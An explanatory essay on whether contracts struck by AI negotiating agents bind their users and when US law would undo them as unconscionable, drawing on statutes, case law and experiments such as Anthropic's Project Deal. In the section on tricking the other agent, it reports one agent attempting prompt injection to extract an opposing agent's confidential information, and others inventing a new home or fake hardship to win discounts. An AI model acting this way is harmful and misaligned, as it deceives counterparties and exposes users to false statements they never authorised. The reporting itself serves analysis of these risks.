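# When a deal struck by an AI negotiator is unconscionable: the legal tests and how far they reach

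## How a deal made by an AI negotiator binds people, and when courts undo deals

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Some people and companies now make contracts through a negotiating agent, an AI system that can bargain and close a deal for its user. The agent looks for sellers, haggles over price and terms, and accepts an offer, sometimes with nobody watching. If the other side's system runs on a much stronger model, the user may end up with a bad deal. The user's options then depend on whether the deal binds someone who never saw it and, if so, whether it is one of the few deals that a court will undo.

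### The starting rule and its exceptions

Courts in common law countries (England, the United States, Australia and others whose law grew out of English cases) start from freedom of contract. Adults and companies may agree to more or less what they like, and judges enforce the agreement without asking whether the exchange was fair. Each side must give something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration, but it can be worth as little as a peppercorn. The usual justification is that buyers and sellers know better than a judge what a thing is worth to them, and that nobody could plan around prices that a court might later revise. Hard bargaining, which means pressing an advantage in ways the law permits, is therefore lawful even when the result is lopsided.

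Judges treat the standard terms on websites, which hardly anyone reads, in much the same way. American courts have generally been reluctant to strike these terms down as unfair, as Patel (2026) notes in *Contracting By Agent*, partly because the customer had a chance to read them before going ahead.

The exceptions make a short list:

- Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that led the other side to agree; lawyers call it fraud when the speaker knew it was false.
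- Mistake is a basic error about the facts, usually one that both sides shared or that one side knew the other was making.
- Incapacity means that a party was too young, too ill or too drunk to make a binding choice.
- Duress occurs when an illegitimate threat leaves a party no reasonable alternative but to agree.
- Undue influence is the use of a relationship of trust, or of overbearing persuasion, to extract an agreement.
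- Unconscionability, chiefly an American doctrine, allows a court to refuse to enforce a deal that came about unfairly and is grossly one-sided.
- Unconscionable dealing, its relative in English and Australian law, is the exploitation of a person under a serious disadvantage.
- Illegality covers agreements to do something that the law forbids.

A bad price is not on the list. It can count towards unconscionability, but judges usually want to see something wrong with the bargaining as well.

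### Void, voidable and unenforceable

"Undoing" a deal can mean several things. A void contract never bound anyone, so neither side can sue on it or make it valid by approving it later. The standard example is an agreement to commit a crime, and *Chapter 10 Real Assent*, a textbook chapter on duress and undue influence, adds contracts that a party entered under physical violence.

A voidable contract binds both sides until the wronged party chooses to set it aside. *Voidable*, a reference entry by Lehman and Phelps, lists the grounds as fraud, mistake, misrepresentation, incapacity, duress, undue influence and abuse of a fiduciary relationship (one in which a person must put another's interests first). Only the victim can set the contract aside, so a party who cheated cannot use that to escape a bargain that turned out badly. A victim who learns the facts but keeps the goods and goes on paying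 will usually have ratified the contract, and can then no longer set it aside.

A court will not give a remedy to a party who sues on an unenforceable contract, even if the contract is otherwise sound. In most American states, for example, a spoken agreement to sell land is unenforceable because the law requires such agreements to be in writing. American unconscionability works in a similar way. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, a judge who finds a contract unconscionable may refuse to enforce it, or may remove the unconscionable clause and enforce the rest.

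### Why a deal that no human saw still binds

An obvious objection to all this is that an agreement needs two minds, and two programs haggling at three in the morning do not supply them. Contract law gave up most of that requirement long before computers. A contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs", in the words of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which the law professor Hoffman quotes in *Agentic...Zombies?*. The case that American students read on the point is Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), in which Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted that the whole thing had been a drunken joke. The seller's words and signature looked serious, and that was enough. (Nearly enough: Hoffman points out that the buyer also had to believe in the deal.)

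In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. An AI negotiator fits this definition.

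Section 14 contains three rules for such transactions. Under the first, the two sides' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions or the resulting terms. The second covers a person who deals with a program, as a shopper does at an online checkout. Under the third, the substantive law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

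The commissioners had simple machines in mind. In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer when incoming information falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms because the order is within its own limits. No one at either company makes a decision at the time. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes earlier and "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In 1999 the commissioners also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and they left judges free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent with such programs in mind.

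The federal E-SIGN Act likewise bars courts from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". New York has its own electronic signature statute, but Proskauer reports that courts there have treated the substance of E-SIGN as part of state law.

Section 14 removes only the objection that no human was involved. It refers to the electronic agents "of the parties" and so assumes that each program belongs to someone. The statement that a machine's actions bind its user is in the prefatory note, which is commentary, not statute, and the Act leaves it to other law to decide whether a particular record is attributable to a particular person. Most important for unfair deals, the same note states that UETA is not a general contracting statute and that the substantive rules of contract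 "remain unaffected". The rules on duress and unconscionability therefore still apply when software negotiates the deal.

James Toomey, who teaches contracts at the University of Iowa, thinks it is a mistake to enforce such deals based only on outward signs. In his test case, as Hoffman retells it, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. An onlooker would see a contract, but Toomey argues that the words may mean nothing because neither program is trying to communicate. He adds that the reasons for enforcing promises (people's autonomy and their reliance on one another) all concern people's minds. Hoffman largely accepts the theory but doubts that it reaches the disputes courts will see. Those disputes involve a supplier who shipped the widgets and a company that chose to deploy the software. If "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, companies would deploy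 more aggressively and disclaim more. Hoffman's view is stronger for ordinary trade between businesses, and 49 state legislatures have taken the same side.

### A tool and not an agent

The remaining question is which legal theory makes a program's bargain binding on its user. Despite the name "AI agent," that theory is not agency law, the rules under which an employee or a broker can bind an employer or a client, according to Deborah DeMott. DeMott was the sole reporter, in effect the chief drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the field. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, DeMott calls agentic AI "an instrumentality" that a developer makes and a user puts to work, and says it is the agent of neither under the common law.

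Mik (2026), reviewing the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, explains that agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, submits to the principal's control, and must pay for losses it causes, which requires assets of its own. Software can do none of this because it has no legal capacity, which Mik says comes from a legislature's decision, not from computational power. The definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) does require one "person" on each side. A comment elsewhere in the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

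That comment includes the words "at present", and Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* builds on them. It argues that the Restatement's drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed rules, and that a system able to handle situations nobody planned for has enough autonomy to deserve personhood. Today's negotiating agents are much closer to that description than to the carmaker's ordering system. But Powell is arguing for a change in the law, and judges have so far ruled the other way.

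In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant off its site. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the ruling is narrow. It concerns "access" under computer-misuse law, and the judges expressly declined to lay down a regime for agentic AI. The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar view in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's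 defence that the bot was legally separate from the company and responsible for itself, and treated it as part of the airline's website. That case concerned misleading information rather than a bargain, but in Quoine v B2C2 Singapore's courts took the same view of trading programs that had made contracts.

Other theories also make the user, not the software, a party to the deal. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes two. Lauren Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying agency rules to hold companies to their contracts without making the software a person. In the view of another commentator, Oliver, whoever sets a program to work makes a standing offer to contract on whatever terms the program proposes. *The Phantom Agent*, an article on legal intent, treats AI systems as non-personal agents and attributes their conduct to identifiable human principals.

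The choice of theory matters more when software goes beyond its instructions. If a human buyer ignores a spending limit, the employer may not be bound by the deal, unless the employer led the seller to believe that the buyer had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and DeMott thinks it could help establish liability for AI tools too. Mik disagrees, because apparent authority requires an outsider to perceive two entities, a principal and a representative, and a customer chatting with a shop's bot may see only the shop. The doctrine fits even worse when the outsider is also a program. Mik adds that if the software is a tool, the doctrine is unnecessary because the user is already responsible for what the tool does.

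That can be harsh, as in Proskauer's example of a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and gets a £250 pair from Britain. The firm reads UETA as making the user responsible by default, but has doubts about tools whose developers had aims of their own. The Act lets a person who makes an error in dealing with a seller's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, cancel the deal if they report the error promptly, return the goods and have had no benefit from them. This relief doesn't apply when two programs deal with each other. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, they must rely on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake, although the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations template, would excuse some surprising actions.

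Users can also bind themselves to an unauthorised deal after it is made. Hoffman describes a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. A company that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal ratifies it, including any terms it hasn't read. If it claims it didn't know about the clause, the other side can reply that the company deliberately avoided looking.

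### Whose conduct the tests examine

If the software is an instrument, the parties to a deal between two negotiating agents are the two users, and a judge has to apply every test for undoing the deal to them. For duress, the judge asks whether one company made, through its software, an illegitimate threat that left the other company no reasonable alternative. Whether the other company's program registered anything like pressure is legally irrelevant. The judge likewise looks for incapacity and disadvantage in the people and firms. But the evidence will consist largely of the messages the software exchanged and the instructions and limits each user gave it. The users may have little to testify about, since they did not take part in the negotiation.

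Developers are not parties to the contract, even though they shape its terms. A company that builds a shopping agent can configure it to favour retailers that share revenue, through settings the user never sees. Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them, according to a summary of her work in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A user with a bad deal may try to recover the loss from the developer, but Proskauer found that the terms of service for early agentic devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. A claim against the developer would also be a separate dispute, and would leave the contract with the seller in force.

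### The bakery's oven

Suppose a bakery needs an oven. It uses a cheap negotiating agent, and the dealer uses one that runs on a frontier model, among the most capable available. The two agents settle on $13,500 for an oven with a market price of $10,000.

Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it would still have accepted. The dealer would have sold for as little as $8,000, and the bakery would have paid at most $14,000. The deal also includes a service plan, and the bakery must pay a heavy fee to leave it.

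## What happens when a stronger AI negotiates against a weaker one

The bakery and the dealer had $6,000 to divide, the gap between their reservation prices. At $13,500, the dealer captured $5,500 of that gap, which makes its surplus share about 92%. The bakery is still $500 better off than if it had walked away. If its agent had agreed to $14,500, the bakery would have been better off with no deal. The same $13,500 price would look worse if the dealer's agent had obtained it by tricking the bakery's agent into revealing its limit.

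A court might treat a poor price, a losing deal and a trick quite differently. Researchers have good data on how often poor prices occur, fairly good data on losing deals and almost none on tricks.

### A somewhat worse price

The most realistic evidence comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran on its own staff. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for one negotiating agent per person and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and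 ping-pong balls.

Four copies of this market ran in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because assignment was random, the results can't be explained by people with nicer things or better instructions choosing the better model. Only one market was real, an all-Opus one that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which one it was after completing a survey.

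Opus users did better on most measures. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other (44 items) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
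| Price when the seller has Opus (all markets) | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when the buyer has Opus (all markets) | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 (not significant) |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 (not significant) |

The $2.68 and $2.45 come from a regression on all 782 transactions, which compares prices for the same item across the four markets. The mean price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13% of that to a seller and 12% to a buyer. The difference was much larger for some items. One participant's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 when Haiku asked for $40 and came down, and for $65 when Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers push the price up.

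The pairing most like the bakery's is an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer. Those deals averaged $24.18, 30% more than the $18.63 average when both sides had Opus. The gap probably overstates what the weaker model cost the buyers. In the regression, swapping an Opus buyer for a Haiku one adds about $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 difference, and the rest may reflect which items those pairs happened to trade. Anthropic acknowledges that although the models were randomly assigned, the deals were not. If Opus agents were also better at spotting promising trades, the regression's price estimates could be too high.

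The gaps are larger when the models vary more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family negotiate the prices of 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. OpenAI's o3 won the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. The much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. As sellers, most models earned about 9.6 times GPT-3.5's total profit, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much.

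Total profit depends on how many sales go through as well as on haggling skill. GPT-3.5 closed many deals at low margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but lost many sales. A cleaner test compared six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger versions bought for less and sold for more.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer models. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, it differed by up to 14.9 points between seller models. If that holds for ovens, the bakery might have saved little by paying for a better agent. In Project Deal, however, a better model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

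The stronger agent is also not always easy to identify. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a wholesale contract, using a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within OpenAI's range, stronger models did modestly better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer captured 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. When selling to other companies' flagships, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's, Gemini-3-Pro, kept 48%.

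Some of this seems to come from a model's habits rather than its capability. When models bargained with copies of themselves, so that both sides were equally capable, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A model can score well on efficiency and still concede whenever it sells. Subscription price and leaderboard rank are therefore unreliable guides to who had the better negotiator.

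### Whether the losing side noticed

In Project Deal, the people with the weaker model gave little sign of noticing. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These participants could compare all four sets of results, which no ordinary user could do.

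Anthropic draws the "uncomfortable implication" that people on the losing end in real markets might not know it. The warning seems right, but the data support it only weakly. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. A sample of that size can easily miss a modest effect, and the 17 to 11 split is in the direction one would expect if some people did notice. The average fairness rating can also mislead, because ratings of 2 and 6 average to 4, the score for a perfectly fair deal. The losses were a few dollars on second-hand goods, and the bundles contained different items, so a person could sensibly prefer the one with the worse prices.

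Still, the owner of the bike sees only the $38, and nothing in that deal shows that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer. This is why a worse deal can go unnoticed, and the size of the sample has little to do with it. A bakery that pays $13,500 for an oven has more reason to check and a market price to check against, but someone has to make the comparison.

### The model and the instructions

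Project Deal suggests that users' own instructions are not the only reason they lose out. Some participants wanted a friendly agent, and others asked for a ruthless one ("negotiate hard and lowball at first"). Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant (p = 0.275). Aggression had no significant effect on whether an item sold (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid, if anything, 56 cents more (p = 0.778). The agents weren't ignoring their instructions. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept up that persona through every listing and counteroffer.

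Anthropic tested this again in a more controlled follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade with the others' agents. Participants also ranked ten books, so the company could score how well each agent had done for its user. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

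Agents instructed to be ruthless had a slight edge, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that every agent in the market could get one. A user can therefore do badly even when the other side has not pressed any advantage.

Instructions mattered much more in other experiments. In the wholesale negotiations, Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A profit agreed in round τ counts for δ^(τ−1) times its face value, so an agent with δ = 0.4 loses 60% of a deal's value by waiting one round. These patience settings explained 90% of the variation in surplus division that the design produced, and all the other factors in that calculation, including capability, explained the remaining 10%. A company can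 choose the discount factor in its agent's instructions, regardless of what delay actually costs the company.

The two findings are compatible. "Negotiate hard" is an instruction about style, which gives the other side no particular reason to concede, whereas an opponent that visibly loses nothing by waiting does. More elaborate prompts may also have effects that a single adjective doesn't. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations with each other, and Liang and Xu describe prompt strategy as a central driver of the results. They also cite work by Imas and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and found that outcomes still varied with the person who wrote the prompt.

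Even giving an agent a spending limit can raise the price the buyer pays. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with large budgets settled early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price, while agents with smaller budgets won significantly larger discounts on the same products. The bakery may have raised its own price by telling its agent that it could spend up to $14,000. A lopsided price alone therefore doesn't show that one side had the better model.

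### Deals worse than no deal

In the wholesale experiment, a losing deal can be identified exactly from each party's profit. The seller makes goods for 30 a unit and the buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*. The buyer's expected profit is 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where *D* is the uncertain demand and E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the expected number of units sold. Both get zero if they fail to agree within ten rounds, so a party with a negative profit would have done better to walk away. Both agents had instructions to reject any such offer.

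An agent can easily overestimate what a deal is worth. For example, a buyer might expect demand of about 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and order 80 to resell at 60 each. Demand will sometimes fall short, and the buyer can never sell more than it has in stock, so on average it will sell about 76 units and take in about 4,560. An agent that multiplies 80 by 60 gets 4,800. It might then agree to pay 4,700, expecting a profit of 100, and leave its user with an expected loss of about 140.

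Liang and Xu found that baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, do not reason step by step before answering, a difference that Liang and Xu link to reliability.

Those baseline models were bargaining against copies of themselves, so the 19.2% reflects the models' own miscalculations, not exploitation by a stronger opponent. That limits its use as evidence of unfair dealing. A frontier model could presumably do more harm to such an agent, but the experiment never paired the two. The error is also easy to prevent. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before an agent may accept a deal, and they deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-offs that companies use in real purchasing systems.

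Zhu and colleagues saw similar failures in consumer sales. Despite explicit instructions, buyer agents sometimes exceeded their users' budgets and seller agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Some buyers offered more than the retail price, even though it was in their prompt. Paying above retail can still be better than not buying if the user wants the item badly enough, but paying more than the user has is usually worse. Other negotiations became repetitive and never reached a deal, which wastes the user's time and may lose them a good purchase but leaves no contract to undo.

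A deal can be useless to the user even at a good price. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent didn't know enough about him, and better haggling would not have prevented the mistake. Project Swap measured this lack of knowledge: after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic thought this was good for such a short conversation, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because of what the agents didn't know about the people they represented.

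### Tricking the other agent

The evidence on manipulation is thin. 凤凰网 reports that in Vaccaro's negotiations, which included employment contracts and leases, agents used new tactics that weakened the opposing agent's ability to look after its user. In one case, an agent tried prompt injection by putting text in its messages that was meant to act as a command and make the other model reveal confidential information. 凤凰网 doesn't report whether the attempt succeeded or how common such attempts were. People wrote the prompts in that competition, so the idea may have come from a person rather than the model.

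If a trick like this had worked on the bakery's agent, the dealer's agent would have learned the $14,000 limit and could have reached $13,500 without any bargaining skill. The price would be the same as after an honest haggle, so only the messages would reveal the trick. The rules on duress and undue influence determine whether the law treats the trick as pressure, deceit or something else.

Project Deal was unlikely to reveal much manipulation, because the traders were colleagues and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The company itself warns that agents working for businesses could face prompt injection and attempts to extract their secrets. Even so, some agents in Project Deal made false statements. While two agents were arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, one apologised for its slow reply and said life had been busy since it moved into a new home, which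 did not exist. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human chatting online. The agent playing a cowboy talked the price of a folding bike down from $75 to $65, partly by describing its tears and the holes in its boots. No one would take the cowboy seriously, but an agent that invents a plausible hardship to get a discount is making a false statement of fact, and its user may never have asked it to.

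None of these experiments tested whether a capability gap makes manipulation more likely. It is reasonable to guess, without data, that the danger is greatest when a weak agent faces a strong one, because a stronger model might be better at both devising tricks and recognising them. According to a person cited in the Financial Times report, as relayed by 凤凰网, Anthropic is working out how suspicious its agents should be of the agents they deal with, and how often they should check with their users.

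### Newer models and real markets

All the models with published figures above are out of date, and some were already old when the researchers tested them. Better models may put an end to deals that are worse than no deal without removing the price differences. In the wholesale experiment, losing contracts disappeared at the flagship tier, but flagships from different companies still divided the surplus very unevenly.

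*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 5, 2026) reports a newer and larger test, in which Yale researchers compared five leading models. The university says the results give some of the clearest answers yet about which system comes out ahead and why. This implies that some system does come out ahead, but the announcement does not name the models or give the size of any gap.

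Even if the five best models negotiated equally well, that would not help the bakery much, because it was using a cheap one. What matters to a user is the gap between their own agent and the one it negotiates against. 凤凰网 reports that Vaccaro thinks the effect could go either way. Good models could give professional bargaining skill to people who never had the time to learn it or the money to hire a negotiator. But if the strongest agents mostly serve those with the most resources, they could add to an existing advantage.

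The settings also leave out much of ordinary commerce. Liang and Xu gave their agents no alternative to the deal being offered, whereas a bakery can ask three dealers for a quote. How much that would help is unknown, but the rival bidders for the ruby show that competition can move a price a long way, in that case in the seller's favour. The Project Deal participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues. The main results also concern prices, payments and quantities. They provide little evidence about the small print, such as the fee the bakery must pay to leave its service plan, and a stronger agent might find it easier to win a clause like that than another $500 on the price.

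The best evidence here comes from Anthropic, which could measure what Haiku cost its users because the same people's goods went through the same market several times with different models. The parties to a real dispute will rarely have such a comparison. The bakery has one negotiation and one price, and its owner can't work out from an average of 12% on second-hand goods how much of the extra $3,500 was due to the model.

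## Procedural unconscionability and how the deal was reached

The bakery can't prove what a better agent would have paid, but under American law it can ask a judge to look at how the two sides arrived at the price and the exit fee. Lawyers call it procedural unconscionability when one side had no real choice or the other side hid something that mattered. The bakery must also show that the terms themselves were harsh, although the worse the process was, the less harsh they have to be.

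### A vague statute and a furniture store

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs unconscionability in sales of goods. It allows a judge to act against a contract or clause that was unconscionable "at the time it was made" (New York State Senate, *Unconscionable Contract or Clause*, 2014). A price is therefore not unconscionable if it looks foolish only because the market fell later.

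The section does not define "unconscionable". According to an official comment published with the District of Columbia's version (D.C. Council, 1963), the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to disturb the "allocation of risks because of superior bargaining power". A frontier model looks a lot like superior bargaining power, so that limit is an obstacle for the bakery.

Judges took their working definition of unconscionability from the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had been buying household goods on instalments from a store in Washington since 1957. Under its printed form, the store owned each item until the customer had paid for it. An obscure clause also spread each payment pro rata across everything the customer was still paying for.

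Suppose a customer owes $100 on a bed and then buys a stereo for $300. Her next $100 payment could have cleared the bed. If the store instead divides it in proportion to the two debts, $25 goes to the bed and $75 to the stereo, leaving $75 owed on the bed. A payment *p* against a total debt *B* multiplies every balance by 1 − *p*/*B*, which is zero only when *p* equals *B*. So the customer owns nothing until she has paid for everything, and each new purchase puts all the earlier ones at risk again.

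Williams had reduced her total debt to $164 when, in April 1962, she bought a stereo for $514.95. She had paid on time for nearly five years, as Farr (2023) notes in *The Other Walker Thomas*, but she soon missed payments, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. The store knew that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the stereo contract listed that figure next to her social worker's name.

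Two lower courts ruled for the store, although the second condemned its conduct and asked Congress to change the law. The D.C. Circuit held that judges could already refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. Judge J. Skelly Wright described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms "unreasonably favorable to the other party". He told judges to consider all the circumstances, including any gross inequality of bargaining power and whether each party, given their education, had a reasonable chance to understand the terms.

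Wright did not decide whether this clause was unconscionable. Nobody had made findings on that question, so the case went back to the trial court. Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams had known "precisely where she stood". He also pointed out that many people on welfare need credit, and that stores willing to offer it to them set their prices to cover the risk.

### Oppression and surprise

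California courts divide the lack of meaningful choice into two elements, oppression and surprise. The California Court of Appeal's *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982) illustrates both in a sale between businesses. Alex Abatti, a lifelong farmer, was planning to grow tomatoes for the first time and needed a machine to sort them by weight. One supplier, Decco, bid at least $60,000 for the machine and a cooler. FMC sold him a sorting machine for about $32,000 and, by his account, told him it ran fast enough to make the cooler unnecessary. At the first harvest, tomatoes piled up at the belt and fungus spread through the damaged fruit. Abatti closed his packing shed within weeks.

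Two clauses on the back of FMC's form would have limited his claim. One disclaimed all warranties, meaning promises about what the machine would do. The other excluded liability for consequential damages, which here meant the lost crop. The trial judge refused to enforce either clause, a jury awarded about $281,000, and the appeal court upheld the result.

Surprise depends on how far the drafter has hidden the disputed terms in a long printed form. FMC's clauses were in the middle of the back page. Nobody suggested that Abatti turn the page over, and he never did. The judges conceded that he could have read it or hired a lawyer, but thought his failure to do so might be excusable because the terms were complex and FMC had not mentioned them.

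Oppression arises when unequal bargaining power leads to "no real negotiation" and no meaningful choice. The best evidence came from FMC's own salesman, who testified that customers could negotiate payment terms but that the legal department supplied everything else. When asked about the terms on the back, he replied, "I'm not empowered to do that, sir." The court found oppression even though Abatti farmed some 8,000 acres and already had a rival bid.

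A party can suffer oppression without surprise. The A & M judges discussed an earlier California case about Graham, a successful rock promoter who had signed the musicians' union's standard contract. The contract let the union choose the arbitrator for any dispute. Graham knew the business and the clause, so it did not surprise him. But the union represented nearly every significant musician, so he could not work without signing its form. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause.

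The California Court of Appeal also said that a party can't escape a term merely because it didn't read it or because the other side was stronger. Businesses usually find both elements harder to prove than consumers do, because judges assume that businesses understand commerce and have more economic power.

### How often courts accept the argument

Judges were slow to use section 2-302. By 1968, sixteen years after the code was first published, they had decided fewer than twenty cases under it, according to Browne and Biksacky's *Unconscionability and the Contingent Assumptions of Contract Theory* (2013). Browne and Biksacky quote Daniel Ostas's earlier finding that unconscionability decisions "mix radical rhetoric with conservative actions".

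*Upgrading Unconscionability* (Boliek, 2022) provides better numbers. Boliek and a team of research assistants read 814 decisions that cited Williams or A & M Produce, counting 19 twice because they cited both. Many concerned arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The success rates below are for decisions with a clear ruling either way.

| Case cited | Term in dispute | Claim succeeded | Claim failed | Success rate |
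|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Arbitration clause | 17 | 56 | 23% |
| Williams | Any other term | 54 | 156 | 26% |
| A & M Produce | Arbitration clause | 103 | 103 | 50% |
| A & M Produce | Any other term | 24 | 93 | 21% |

The 50% success rate mostly reflects California, where courts distrust arbitration clauses despite a federal statute that favours them. For other terms, Boliek reports much lower success rates, 14.8% in the Williams line and 5.3% in the A & M line, and suggests that at 5.3% a claim really would be "the last refuge of fools". But those percentages are shares of all the citing decisions, including the arbitration cases and the many decisions that did not rule on the point. Among decisions that did, the success rates are close, at 26% and 21%.

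As a rough guide, then, the bakery has a one-in-four or one-in-five chance of defeating the exit fee, though its real chances are probably lower because the count mixes businesses with consumers. The count also leaves out disputes that settled or that a lawyer advised a client to drop.

### When an agent has read every clause

AI weakens the surprise argument more than any other. In February 2026, the California Supreme Court decided *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.*, which involved a job applicant who had five minutes to complete a packet of forms. One form contained an arbitration clause of about 900 words in roughly three vertical inches of blurred type, including a 214-word sentence. The court found an unusually high degree of surprise. It also held that tiny print is only a procedural fault and doesn't make a fair term unfair, but that judges must examine the terms of such a document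 more closely.

Hardly any of this would hinder a negotiating agent. It usually receives contract text as plain characters with no type size, and it can process 900 words in seconds. The oven dealer could fairly argue that nothing was hidden from a system that had processed every line.

However, an agent can read a clause and still miss its effect. The judges in Fuentes counted legal jargon and unexplained references to statutes as surprise, along with the print. In Williams, the main difficulty was working out the clause's effect. To see the danger, a reader had to combine the payment and default rules and consider purchases the customer had not yet made.

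The relevant terms may also be spread over several documents. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes purchases in which a consumer's contract with the agent's operator authorises automated buying, while the shop's terms allow only purchases that a human starts. An agent that read only one of the two would not find the conflict.

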